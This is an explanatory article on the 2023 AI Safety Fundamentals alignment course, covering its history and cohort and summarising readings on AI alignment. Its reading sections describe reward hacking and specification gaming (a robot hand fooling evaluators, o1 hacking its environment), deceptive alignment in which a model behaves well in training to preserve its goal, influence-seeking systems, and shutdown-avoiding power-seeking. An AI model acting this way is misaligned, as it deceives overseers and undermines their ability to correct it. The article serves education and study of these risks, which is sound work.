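# The 2023 AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course: curriculum, cohort and projects

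## Who ran the course and what happened in 2023

AI Safety Fundamentals was a free, part-time online course on AI alignment. Each week participants read a short list of papers and essays and discussed them in small groups, and they finished with a project of their own. The course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) until June 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact ran the 2023 version, using a syllabus by the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

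AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and use them want. It arises because developers mostly train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system can learn something other than what its developers intended. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), also includes technical topics such as adversarial robustness (roughly, how well a system copes with inputs meant to fool it).

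### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

The course grew out of a reading group on AI safety papers run in 2020 by Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local branch of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. To fix this, Ngo offered that November to put together a curriculum that would take people through the field in a sensible order. He and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, tried it out between January and March 2021, each leading a group of five organisers of local AI safety groups.

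The Cambridge team then opened applications online. It expected about 50 but received more than 250. It accepted 168 participants and 28 facilitators for the summer of 2021. Another round followed in 2022.

In August 2022 the people who had done most of this work founded BlueDot Impact as a separate organisation. They had also been running a course on alternative proteins, and BlueDot Impact said in its founding announcement that they wanted to focus solely on courses. They thought many capable people already cared about problems like this one but needed help to move into a new career. The course was therefore meant to recruit people from the start, which shaped whom BlueDot looked for and how it later judged the results. Jamie Bernardi, a physics graduate who had worked as a machine-learning engineer, was co-founder and AI safety lead when Pour (2023) interviewed him for a podcast in September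 2023. Ngo, by then on the governance team at OpenAI, remained in charge of the alignment syllabus.

### The February to April round

Applications for the 2023 round closed on 5 January, and BlueDot Impact aimed to reply to applicants by mid-January. It announced eight weeks of reading and online discussion followed by a four-week "capstone project", at around four hours a week throughout. BlueDot kept the weekly load low so that people could take the course alongside a full-time job or a degree. It grouped participants into cohorts by their machine learning experience and their existing knowledge of AI safety, and gave each cohort a facilitator who knew the field.

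The course organisers most wanted participants who could plausibly go on to technical alignment research, such as professional software engineers and students of computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. They expected a quarter to a half of the places to go to people with other backgrounds, including those running local groups who wanted to understand the ideas better.

Mitchell Reynolds, whom BlueDot paid to facilitate one cohort, outlined the course week by week in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. An optional week 0 introduced machine learning. Weeks 1 to 3 covered artificial general intelligence and how training can go wrong, weeks 4 and 5 covered supervising AI on tasks too hard for one person to check, and week 6 covered looking inside neural networks. Week 7 was on governance by default, but cohorts could instead choose agent foundations, a more mathematical study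 of what it means to be a goal-directed agent. Reynolds's cohort chose agent foundations, though he preferred governance. He estimated that the materials for weeks 1 to 7 took 80 to 110 minutes a week and the whole course about 30 hours, which fits BlueDot's four hours a week reasonably well.

A participant's blog, Lisa Contemplates, helps date the course. Its week 4 entry, *AGISF*, opens by marking International Women's Day (8 March). At one unit a week, that puts week 7 at the end of March and the projects in April, which matches the announcement.

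BlueDot Impact had spent the preceding months working with pedagogy experts and building ways for participants to meet one another, but its systems for running the course were still fairly basic. Its report on 2023 described a static web page that was clunky to update, staff who needed five to ten minutes to move one student to another cohort by hand, and no marketing beyond word of mouth. BlueDot also did not track attendance or know whether students were finishing the readings, so any completion figure for early 2023 would have to rely on self-reports that BlueDot called patchy.

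The number of participants is unclear too. In a short history on its website, BlueDot Impact reports training 900 people in 2023, but it also taught governance and biosecurity that year, so the alignment round can account for only some of them. In the same history, it reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022. Both figures are hard to reconcile with its report on 2023, in which it counted over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022. BlueDot may have counted different things on the two pages.

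### The rest of the year

Recordings of the readings began to appear in May. TYPE III AUDIO, which narrates written work, produced them for BlueDot, and more than 50 episodes were available by 19 May. Its launch post, *You can now listen to the “AI Safety Fundamentals” courses*, announced podcasts of most of the core readings from the alignment and governance syllabuses.

BlueDot Impact changed its website's name from "AGI Safety Fundamentals" to "AI Safety Fundamentals" in June. It mentioned the change in an advertisement for its governance course, which gave no reason but said a post explaining it would follow within a week. In October, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), a charity that supports local effective altruism groups, was still pointing organisers to "AGISF", the abbreviation of the old name.

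BlueDot's summer course was about governance, meaning how laws, institutions and company policies might limit the risks from AI. It ran for twelve weeks, from July to September, again with eight weeks of reading and four weeks of project work. The weekly load rose to about five hours because BlueDot added an hour of questions and answers with an expert to the reading and discussion. BlueDot now gave priority to people with policy experience, technical people who wanted to contribute to governance, and students exploring a governance career. It had originally announced a governance course for early 2023.

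In October it piloted a course on pandemics with about 100 professionals from medicine, public health and synthetic biology. By the end of the year it had redesigned the alignment course and moved its courses to a new website where students could tick off what they had read.

BlueDot's own account strongly suggests that it ran no other alignment round between the February to April 2023 round and the redesigned course. In *How to do an excellent AI alignment project*, a guide BlueDot published on 10 April 2024 for participants in the redesigned course, Jones (2024) wrote that the previous alignment round was "back in March 2023". March falls in the middle of the February to April round, so there is no reason to read this as a different one. Roughly a year therefore passed between facilitated alignment rounds. Material from the time can give the opposite impression. TYPE III AUDIO told listeners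 that BlueDot facilitated its courses several times a year and advertised a "July cohort", but that cohort was for governance.

### Taking the course without BlueDot

In the second half of 2023, people who wanted to study alignment could still read the syllabus online for free. Ngo had intended this, writing in the archived 2022 version that people could read the curriculum alone or in a discussion course. He invited those reading alone to apply to the course's Slack workspace to talk to others. BlueDot also offered a version for groups that preferred to do all the reading during a two-hour weekly session, without preparing beforehand.

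The effective altruism group at New York University Abu Dhabi (EA NYUAD) planned to use that version. Its application form, due by 17 June 2023, described a seven-week programme between June and August, with cohorts of four or five meeting for an hour's discussion each week. Group members would facilitate, and would know a fair amount about alignment but not necessarily be researchers. The form shows that the programme was planned, but not how many people attended. Still, someone could have taken "AI Safety Fundamentals" in the summer of 2023 even if BlueDot didn't run an alignment round then.

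In *AI Safety 101*, two instructors described ten two-hour sessions for Master's students at ENS Ulm, a university in Paris. They had based the sessions loosely on Ngo's curriculum and were turning them into a textbook. They dated the sessions only to "last year", so these may have come before BlueDot's 2023 round.

BlueDot estimated in its report on 2023 that over 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula for their own courses, which it said it had not actively encouraged. It did not explain how it reached this number, which covers all its curricula, not just alignment. If the number is roughly right, BlueDot's own cohorts were only part of the syllabus's readership, and perhaps not the largest part. BlueDot Impact later merged the AI Safety Fundamentals website into its own, but the name stayed in use. MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered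 an eight-week reading group under that name with its own curriculum (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026).

### The project phase

BlueDot set few requirements for the project in the last four weeks of the 2023 round. Its application announcement mentioned no required product. It described the project as a chance for participants to pull together their views on the field and consider how to act on them, or to start building skills and experience for the next step in their careers. At four hours a week, participants had about 16 hours in total, which was enough time for a career plan but not much for a piece of research.

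Many participants seem to have produced career plans. Jones recalled that the 2023 projects were "more focused on things like career planning", and that BlueDot had come to think people should do research instead because skills transfer poorly from one kind of task to another. He said the organisers had not run the project phase as well as they had wanted, and that relatively few of the projects were excellent. In its report on 2023, BlueDot called the February projects "totally unstructured and not helpful".

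Both judgements come from an organisation explaining why its newer version was better, which gives it some motive to make the old one look worse. But organisations rarely volunteer that part of their product was useless, and the two accounts agree on the main point. Outsiders cannot easily check either account against the projects themselves. Jones had no 2023 alignment projects to show, partly because BlueDot had never got round to asking participants for permission to publish them.

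Jones also called this the first course with which "we" had tried projects. That can only be true of BlueDot as an organisation, because the Cambridge team had offered an optional project in the summer of 2021. It was meant to take about ten hours over four weeks, and many participants said afterwards that they needed more time, or more support from their cohort, their facilitator or an expert. So the trouble with leaving people to organise their own projects was not entirely new in 2023.

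### What facilitators and participants wrote

A few people described the course publicly at the time. Their accounts are useful for understanding what a week of it involved, but they are poor evidence of how well it worked overall, because people who drop out of a free online course seldom write about it.

Reynolds took the course in 2021 and facilitated cohorts in 2022 and 2023. He hoped to sharpen his own understanding and meet future colleagues. He observed that most participants were technical, which matches the audience BlueDot had asked for. He thought this was valuable even if some of them ended up making AI more capable, since such people should also know about safety. He planned to condense the 30-hour course into 30 minutes of reading. He summarized the first three weeks in his own words. The section for the fourth week is labeled "ChatGPT", and those for the fifth and sixth have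 only headings.

The Lisa Contemplates blog gives a participant's view of the same material. In *ArtificiaI General Intelligence Safety Fundamentals Notes* (2023), the blogger worked through the readings one after another, copied out formulas, and admitted to being lost in places, for instance over a setting that limits how far training can move a language model from its starting point. The notes also contain slips. For example, a study found that people preferred a small model's summaries to those of a model about ten times its size, but Lisa wrote at one point that the summaries were ten times better. Lisa planned to try explaining to the rest of the cohort a difficult argument about why AI systems might not become deceptive in the way some researchers fear. The discussion groups existed for this kind of exchange. Another post from the spring, *AGI Safety Fundamentals 2023 Notes*, links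 to a participant's notes on the core readings and thanks BlueDot for the course. Its writer, possibly the same person, was finishing a capstone project and had found summarising the readings "extremely rewarding".

The most varied reactions are in a May discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Thread*, Clifford (2023), who had just finished the course, asked others what they thought of it. Clifford reported becoming much more motivated to work on AI, but said recent events might have contributed. Not everyone who replied said which round they had taken, so some of the comments may concern earlier versions. One participant, Lizka, usually spent two to three hours preparing for each session, and sometimes as many as five, and found that the extra effort continued to help. She valued having people correct her when she misused a term. Between sessions she used Anthropic's chatbot Claude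 for the same purpose, though it agreed with her too readily and missed some of her mistakes. She also worried that some of the approaches in the readings were out of date.

Michel wished the course had included more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. Two days later, Sarah Cheng wrote that the course had been well worth her time as an introduction to the field, but that it had not changed her mind much and she had hoped for more argument on both sides of whether AI threatens humanity's survival. She may have read Michel's comment first, so the two complaints may not be independent. The lack of counter-arguments fits the course's purpose, since BlueDot was looking mainly for people ready to work on the problem and Ngo's syllabus gave much of its space to proposed solutions. Nobody in the thread mentioned the projects.

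## The readings on reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation

BlueDot Impact still keeps the 2023 syllabus online, with a notice telling new students to take the 2024 course instead. The archived version, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, has ten units:

0. Introduction to machine learning
1. Artificial general intelligence
2. Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence
3. Goal misgeneralisation
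4. Task decomposition for scalable oversight
5. Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight
6. Interpretability
7. Governance
8. Agent foundations
9. Careers and projects

The archived curriculum may differ from the one the February cohorts saw. BlueDot Impact's *Interpretability* (2023), an archived page with a menu of all the units, gives reading times for every unit except 6. These match the times Reynolds recorded in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* for units 2, 4 and 8, but not for units 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7. Most of the gaps are small, though the introduction to machine learning takes 45 minutes in the archive and 165 in Reynolds's list. Reynolds included some readings he chose himself, but extra readings can't explain why his time for unit 1 is shorter (95 minutes against 110), so BlueDot probably edited some units later.

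Participants in the February round didn't all read the same things. Reynolds marked the harder readings "Advanced ML" and listed easier ones beside them. In unit 3, the harder readings included two essays by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and the easier ones were a video by Robert Miles and an essay by Ajeya Cotra. The week 3 notes on the Lisa Contemplates blog, *AGI Fundamentals*, cover Miles and Cotra but not Steinhardt. The archive lists the harder readings as the core ones, so it probably makes the course look more technical than it was for many participants.

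### When the reward is wrong

Unit 2 is about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. The first reading, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), collects cases where a system earned its reward without doing what the designers wanted. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks was difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top.

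The Lego experiment is a toy example from a list of about 60 cases, all chosen because something went wrong, so it shows that specification gaming happens but not how often. Krakovna and colleagues were more concerned that mistakes in the reward matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong learning algorithm can easily find a loophole that a weak one may never find. The Lego reward is easy to repair once someone has watched the block flip, but it is much harder to think of every condition a reward needs beforehand.

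### Learning the reward from people

One response to reward misspecification is to stop writing rewards by hand. Most people can recognise a backflip, but few could define one in terms of joint angles and velocities. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained agents on people's judgements, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

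The method begins with comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores to get a total, R. From the totals it predicts the chance that the person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

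Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log P for the choices people made. If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is about 0.31 if the person picks A and about 1.31 if they pick B, so wrong predictions change the scores more than right ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the reward model's score. This process repeats, with people comparing new clips as the agent improves.

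Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true score from the agent. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robotics tasks. Atari was harder, though with 5,500 human comparisons the agents improved at most games and beat the standard algorithm in the driving game Enduro. They never got past the first level of Qbert. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to the assigned blog post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

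The same post describes a robot that was trained to grasp an object but fooled its evaluators by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Because the reward came from human feedback rather than a formula, the error lay in what the evaluators could see, and the researchers could fix it only after somebody noticed.

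The feedback also has to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries. They preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained this way to those by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement from human feedback came from longer summaries.

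The most important result for unit 2 came from training models to chase the reward model's score more or less aggressively. Each model's reward was

reward model's score − β × log(π / π₀)

where π is the probability the model gives to a summary and π₀ is the probability it gave before RLHF. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and a smaller β lets it drift further. A little optimisation produced summaries that people liked more. With further optimisation the reward model predicted more improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores ran opposite to their preferences. It had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries and was unreliable outside it. It also favoured length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model chose the improved version 63% of the time, while other people chose it 76%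 of the time.

This is stronger evidence than the robot hand, because Stiennon and colleagues varied the amount of optimisation and measured the effect on quality. But they studied one task, with an early version of their reward model, so the turning point could be different for another system. BlueDot Impact wrongly wrote in *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence*, its archived page for unit 2, that they had trained a model to summarise books. It may have been thinking of a separate paper on summarising books, which it assigned in *Task decomposition for scalable oversight*, the page for unit 4.

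Unit 2 also introduces inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave instead of asking them to compare options. Paul Christiano objected that people are biased and make mistakes, so a system would have to understand those flaws before it could infer their preferences, and that seems very hard from observation alone.

The unit's remaining reading on reward hacking, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), presents an argument rather than an experiment. They expected reward hacking to get worse as models develop situational awareness, by which they meant the ability to use facts about oneself and one's circumstances, such as what the supervisors are looking for. A model with this ability could behave well where people were likely to catch misbehaviour, and exploit the reward elsewhere. Penalising it when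 it was caught might then only teach it to misbehave more subtly.

In 2022 this was mostly a prediction. When Ngo and colleagues revised the paper in March 2025, they could cite examples from large language models. OpenAI had observed its o1 model hacking its own virtual environment to obtain hidden information it needed for a task. Wen and colleagues had found in 2024 that more RLHF made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct, and Bondarenko and colleagues reported further cases of reward hacking in 2025. *When Your AIs Deceive You* links the finding on false answers to a problem that also affected the robot hand, which is that human evaluators often see only part of what is going on. Helping people check a model's answers would serve the same purpose as the white lines, and BlueDot presented scalable oversight, the subject of unit 4, as an approach to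 preventing reward misspecification.

### Why different goals might lead to power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. BlueDot used it to connect small failures like the flipped Lego block to the possibility of people losing control of AI. If nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to gain power, even a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous.

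Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. They used Markov decision processes, simple models of an environment made up of states and actions that move an agent between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state. They defined the agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

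POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The agent tends to have more power in states with more options, because it can reach good outcomes under more of the reward functions.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three end points in six ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function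 favour the larger set as favour the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result for one small environment, proving that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements.

The theorem covers only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good reward functions. BlueDot overstated the result when it described the paper as proving that "many agents converge to power-seeking". But it also cautioned participants that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce systems that maximise reward. If it doesn't, we may learn little about trained systems from a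 theorem about maximisers, and developers have to ask what goals those systems learn.

### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

In goal misgeneralisation, the designers choose a correct reward but the system still learns the wrong goal. This can happen because several goals would earn the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent in a simulated 3D world that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalised for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that too, and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

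They contrasted this with a failure of capability. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it still steered skilfully around obstacles, and its skill made the outcome worse. Under their definition of goal misgeneralisation, the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The system need not represent that goal internally.

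They also found a milder case in a language model. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked for the value of 6.

The sphere-following agent is better evidence of goal misgeneralisation than most of the researchers' other examples because they hadn't designed it to fail. They said they built many of the others to show the problem, so those examples are little evidence of how common it is. More varied training can help, for instance by including unreliable bots alongside experts, but developers have to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter.

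It can also be hard to tell a wrong goal from a wrong reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative because it saw few harmful questions in training, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues left open which explanation was right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that goal misgeneralisation and reward misspecification can occur in the same system.

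The introduction to BlueDot Impact's archived page for unit 3, *Goal misgeneralisation*, correctly defines goal misgeneralisation by a system's behaviour in new situations, and "inner misalignment", a roughly equivalent term, by what the system represents internally. Further down, the page's note on the paper by Ngo and colleagues swaps the two definitions.

### Deceptive alignment

Steinhardt defended thought experiments as a way to anticipate the behaviour of future AI in his first essay, and used one to introduce deceptive alignment in his second. Neither essay reports empirical experiments. In BlueDot Impact's summary, he assumed that a neural network develops an internal objective that differs from the one its developers are training it towards. The network then has an incentive to perform well during training, because this preserves its own objective, but may suddenly start to misbehave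 once deployed.

In *AGI Fundamentals*, the blogger recorded a simple example from Miles's video. An agent wants apples, but its developers want it to reach an exit. It will go through two episodes of training and three of deployment. If it takes an apple in the first episode, training changes its goal and it ends up with one apple. If it heads for the exit in both training episodes, it can take three apples during deployment. Shah and colleagues made the related point that a deceptive model and a well-behaved one would act identically in training, so developers couldn't tell from the scores which one they had.

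The argument applies only to a network that already has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, can predict that training could change it, and can plan accordingly. The thought experiment shows why such a network might deceive its developers, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

BlueDot assigned Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) in both units, presumably because its two parts describe different failures. In Part I, which fits unit 2, people use AI to pursue things they can measure, and the measures gradually diverge from what they care about. For example, law enforcement might reduce reported crimes by suppressing complaints, creating a false sense of security. In Part II, which fits unit 3, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and they score well because doing good work helps them gain it. They cooperate until so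 much depends on automation that people couldn't recover if many systems failed together.

Christiano thought it "very plausible" that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default, since many different goals could lead to influence-seeking. But he noted that training changes systems gradually, so they might learn roughly the right goal before they were sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He also thought there was no sharp distinction between a measure breaking down and a system that was never pursuing it, so the course's two units separate these problems more sharply than he did.

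Since then, researchers have found more direct evidence of situational awareness, which deceptive alignment requires. Ngo and colleagues reported in their revised paper that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of difficult questions on topics such as its architecture and training. They also cited a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues found that language models could describe behaviour they had learned in fine-tuning, even though the training data never described it. Neither result shows that a model has an objective of its own to protect, but participants in early 2023 had much less evidence that models could accurately describe themselves.

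## The readings on scalable oversight and interpretability

RLHF works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad, but the robot hand in unit 2 fooled people who were watching it. Units 4 and 5 covered ways to help people judge behaviour better.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can't easily test methods for supervising AI that outperforms everyone, because nobody could check the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopts sandwiching, a workaround proposed by Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than laypeople but less capable than experts. The laypeople try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did. For instance, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would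 grade it.

The experiment was a simplified version that used answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model while answering multiple-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions, many on specialised subjects. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each of these questions, too little time to read the story.

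| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better on both tasks than either did alone, but the human results come from only eight people, four per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded two others who had scored 84% and 89% without help, because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model on their own. The MMLU test barely met that requirement, since the model answering directly did no better than the average participant.

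Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which overseers of a more capable system wouldn't have. They still became overconfident. When the group's combined vote gave 99% confidence to an answer on an MMLU question, that answer was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims that the model stated confidently, which is the failure that scalable oversight is supposed to prevent.

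### Iterated amplification

The main proposal in unit 4 was iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers that a person puts together with the model's help. An example task uses five lockers, each containing a note that names another locker. The notes lead from locker 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The task is to find which locker someone reaches after following a given number of notes.

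1. At first the model answers at random. The overseer can open lockers, so they can answer two-step questions alone: 1 leads to 3, which leads to 5. The model trains on these answers until it can give them itself.
2. To answer a four-step question from locker 1, the overseer asks the model two easier ones. Two steps from 1 lead to 5, and two steps from 5 lead to 4, so the answer is 4. The model then trains to give four-step answers directly.
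3. The overseer splits eight-step questions into pairs of four-step questions, and the process repeats.

The number of steps the model can handle doubles each time, while the overseer's job stays the same size.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five toy problems, including a 64-item version of the locker task and finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. To save the overseer's time, a second model learned to imitate how the overseer split questions and combined answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations per task, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers.

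However, the overseer was a hand-written program. The experiment shows that the training process can work when someone already knows how to break up the task, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show whether people can do this for real problems.

Their case for optimism was that splitting a task only has to help a little. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from their joint answer. Organisations of people often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of a model wouldn't have.

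Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tried a related method on a more realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People gave feedback at each level by comparing a summary with the passage or summaries it was based on, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

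Wu and colleagues paid people to read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of them out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and more than 15% scored five, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's. Many read like lists of events. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model summarized this as a marriage proposal because it was given only that passage.

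Iterated amplification assumes that people can break a task into parts that are easier to evaluate and then combine the answers. Wu and colleagues showed that this works passably for summarising books, but left open which other tasks it suits. Some tasks may not divide neatly. In a mystery novel, for example, a detail may seem too minor to include in a chapter summary but turn out to matter 200 pages later.

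### AI-written critiques

Unit 5 began with a simpler form of help, in which a model points out flaws for a person to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise short summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead the reader. The critiques raised the share of people who spotted this flaw from 27% to 45%, according to *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the OpenAI blog post that course participants read.

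Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models point out all the flaws they can detect. They had a model write two answers and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model judged which answer was more likely to be flawed. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged how serious the criticisms were. For summaries, the model's own judgement picked better answers than its critiques did, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models.

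OpenAI took this to mean that models know about problems they can't or don't explain. That would be worrying, since a critique is useful to an overseer only if it includes what the model has noticed. But Saunders and colleagues also offered a less worrying explanation, that the model might have recognised the writing style of people whose summaries tended to be worse. The gap varied by task, appearing in a logic puzzle but reversing in addition, where critiques worked better than the model's own judgement.

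McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) later extended critiques to harder material in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using RLHF to train models to criticise code. People preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Asked where to go on holiday, one might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debaters still disagree, rather than compare everything about the two places.

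Debate can reduce a huge problem to a small one. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first debater gives counts for its two halves, and they continue until only one number is left, after about 20 rounds. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

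Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. ("Quick" and "reasonable" here mean growing no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.)

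Real debaters aren't perfect and real judges have biases, so the debate proposal also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. BlueDot's *Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight*, the syllabus page for unit 5, states this assumption as the claim that truthful arguments are more persuasive.

Irving and colleagues tested the claim with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debates, two programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The program arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

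The test was hard in one respect, because the honest side had to beat all nine possible lies about a picture. But the liar had to commit to one digit at the start. When it could change its answer, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. Neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas debaters using language can misquote, exaggerate and change the subject. The experiment supports the claim in a game where all the evidence is genuine, but has little bearing on how people would judge an argument in words.

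Two of the optional readings gave reasons for doubt. In one of them, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges five minutes with a long story and two possible answers to a question about it. For some judgements, they also provided arguments for both answers and a round of counter-arguments. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Encouraging judges to abstain when unsure didn't make the arguments more useful.

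The result of Parrish and colleagues is direct evidence about human judges, which the digit experiment did not provide. But people rather than AI systems wrote the arguments, and two rounds may be too few to expose a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion, so the earlier result probably doesn't settle whether debate works in general.

Barnes and Christiano raised the other, more fundamental objection in *Debate update* (2020). They ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater can say only that some step is probably wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano called this the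 obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrated it with a number so large that nobody can factor it. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The opponent may be able to prove that the number isn't prime, which means one of the two claims is false, but can't tell which one without finding a factor. The prime-counting debate has the same weakness, because the opponent has to know which half of the count is wrong. The PSPACE proof avoids this by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

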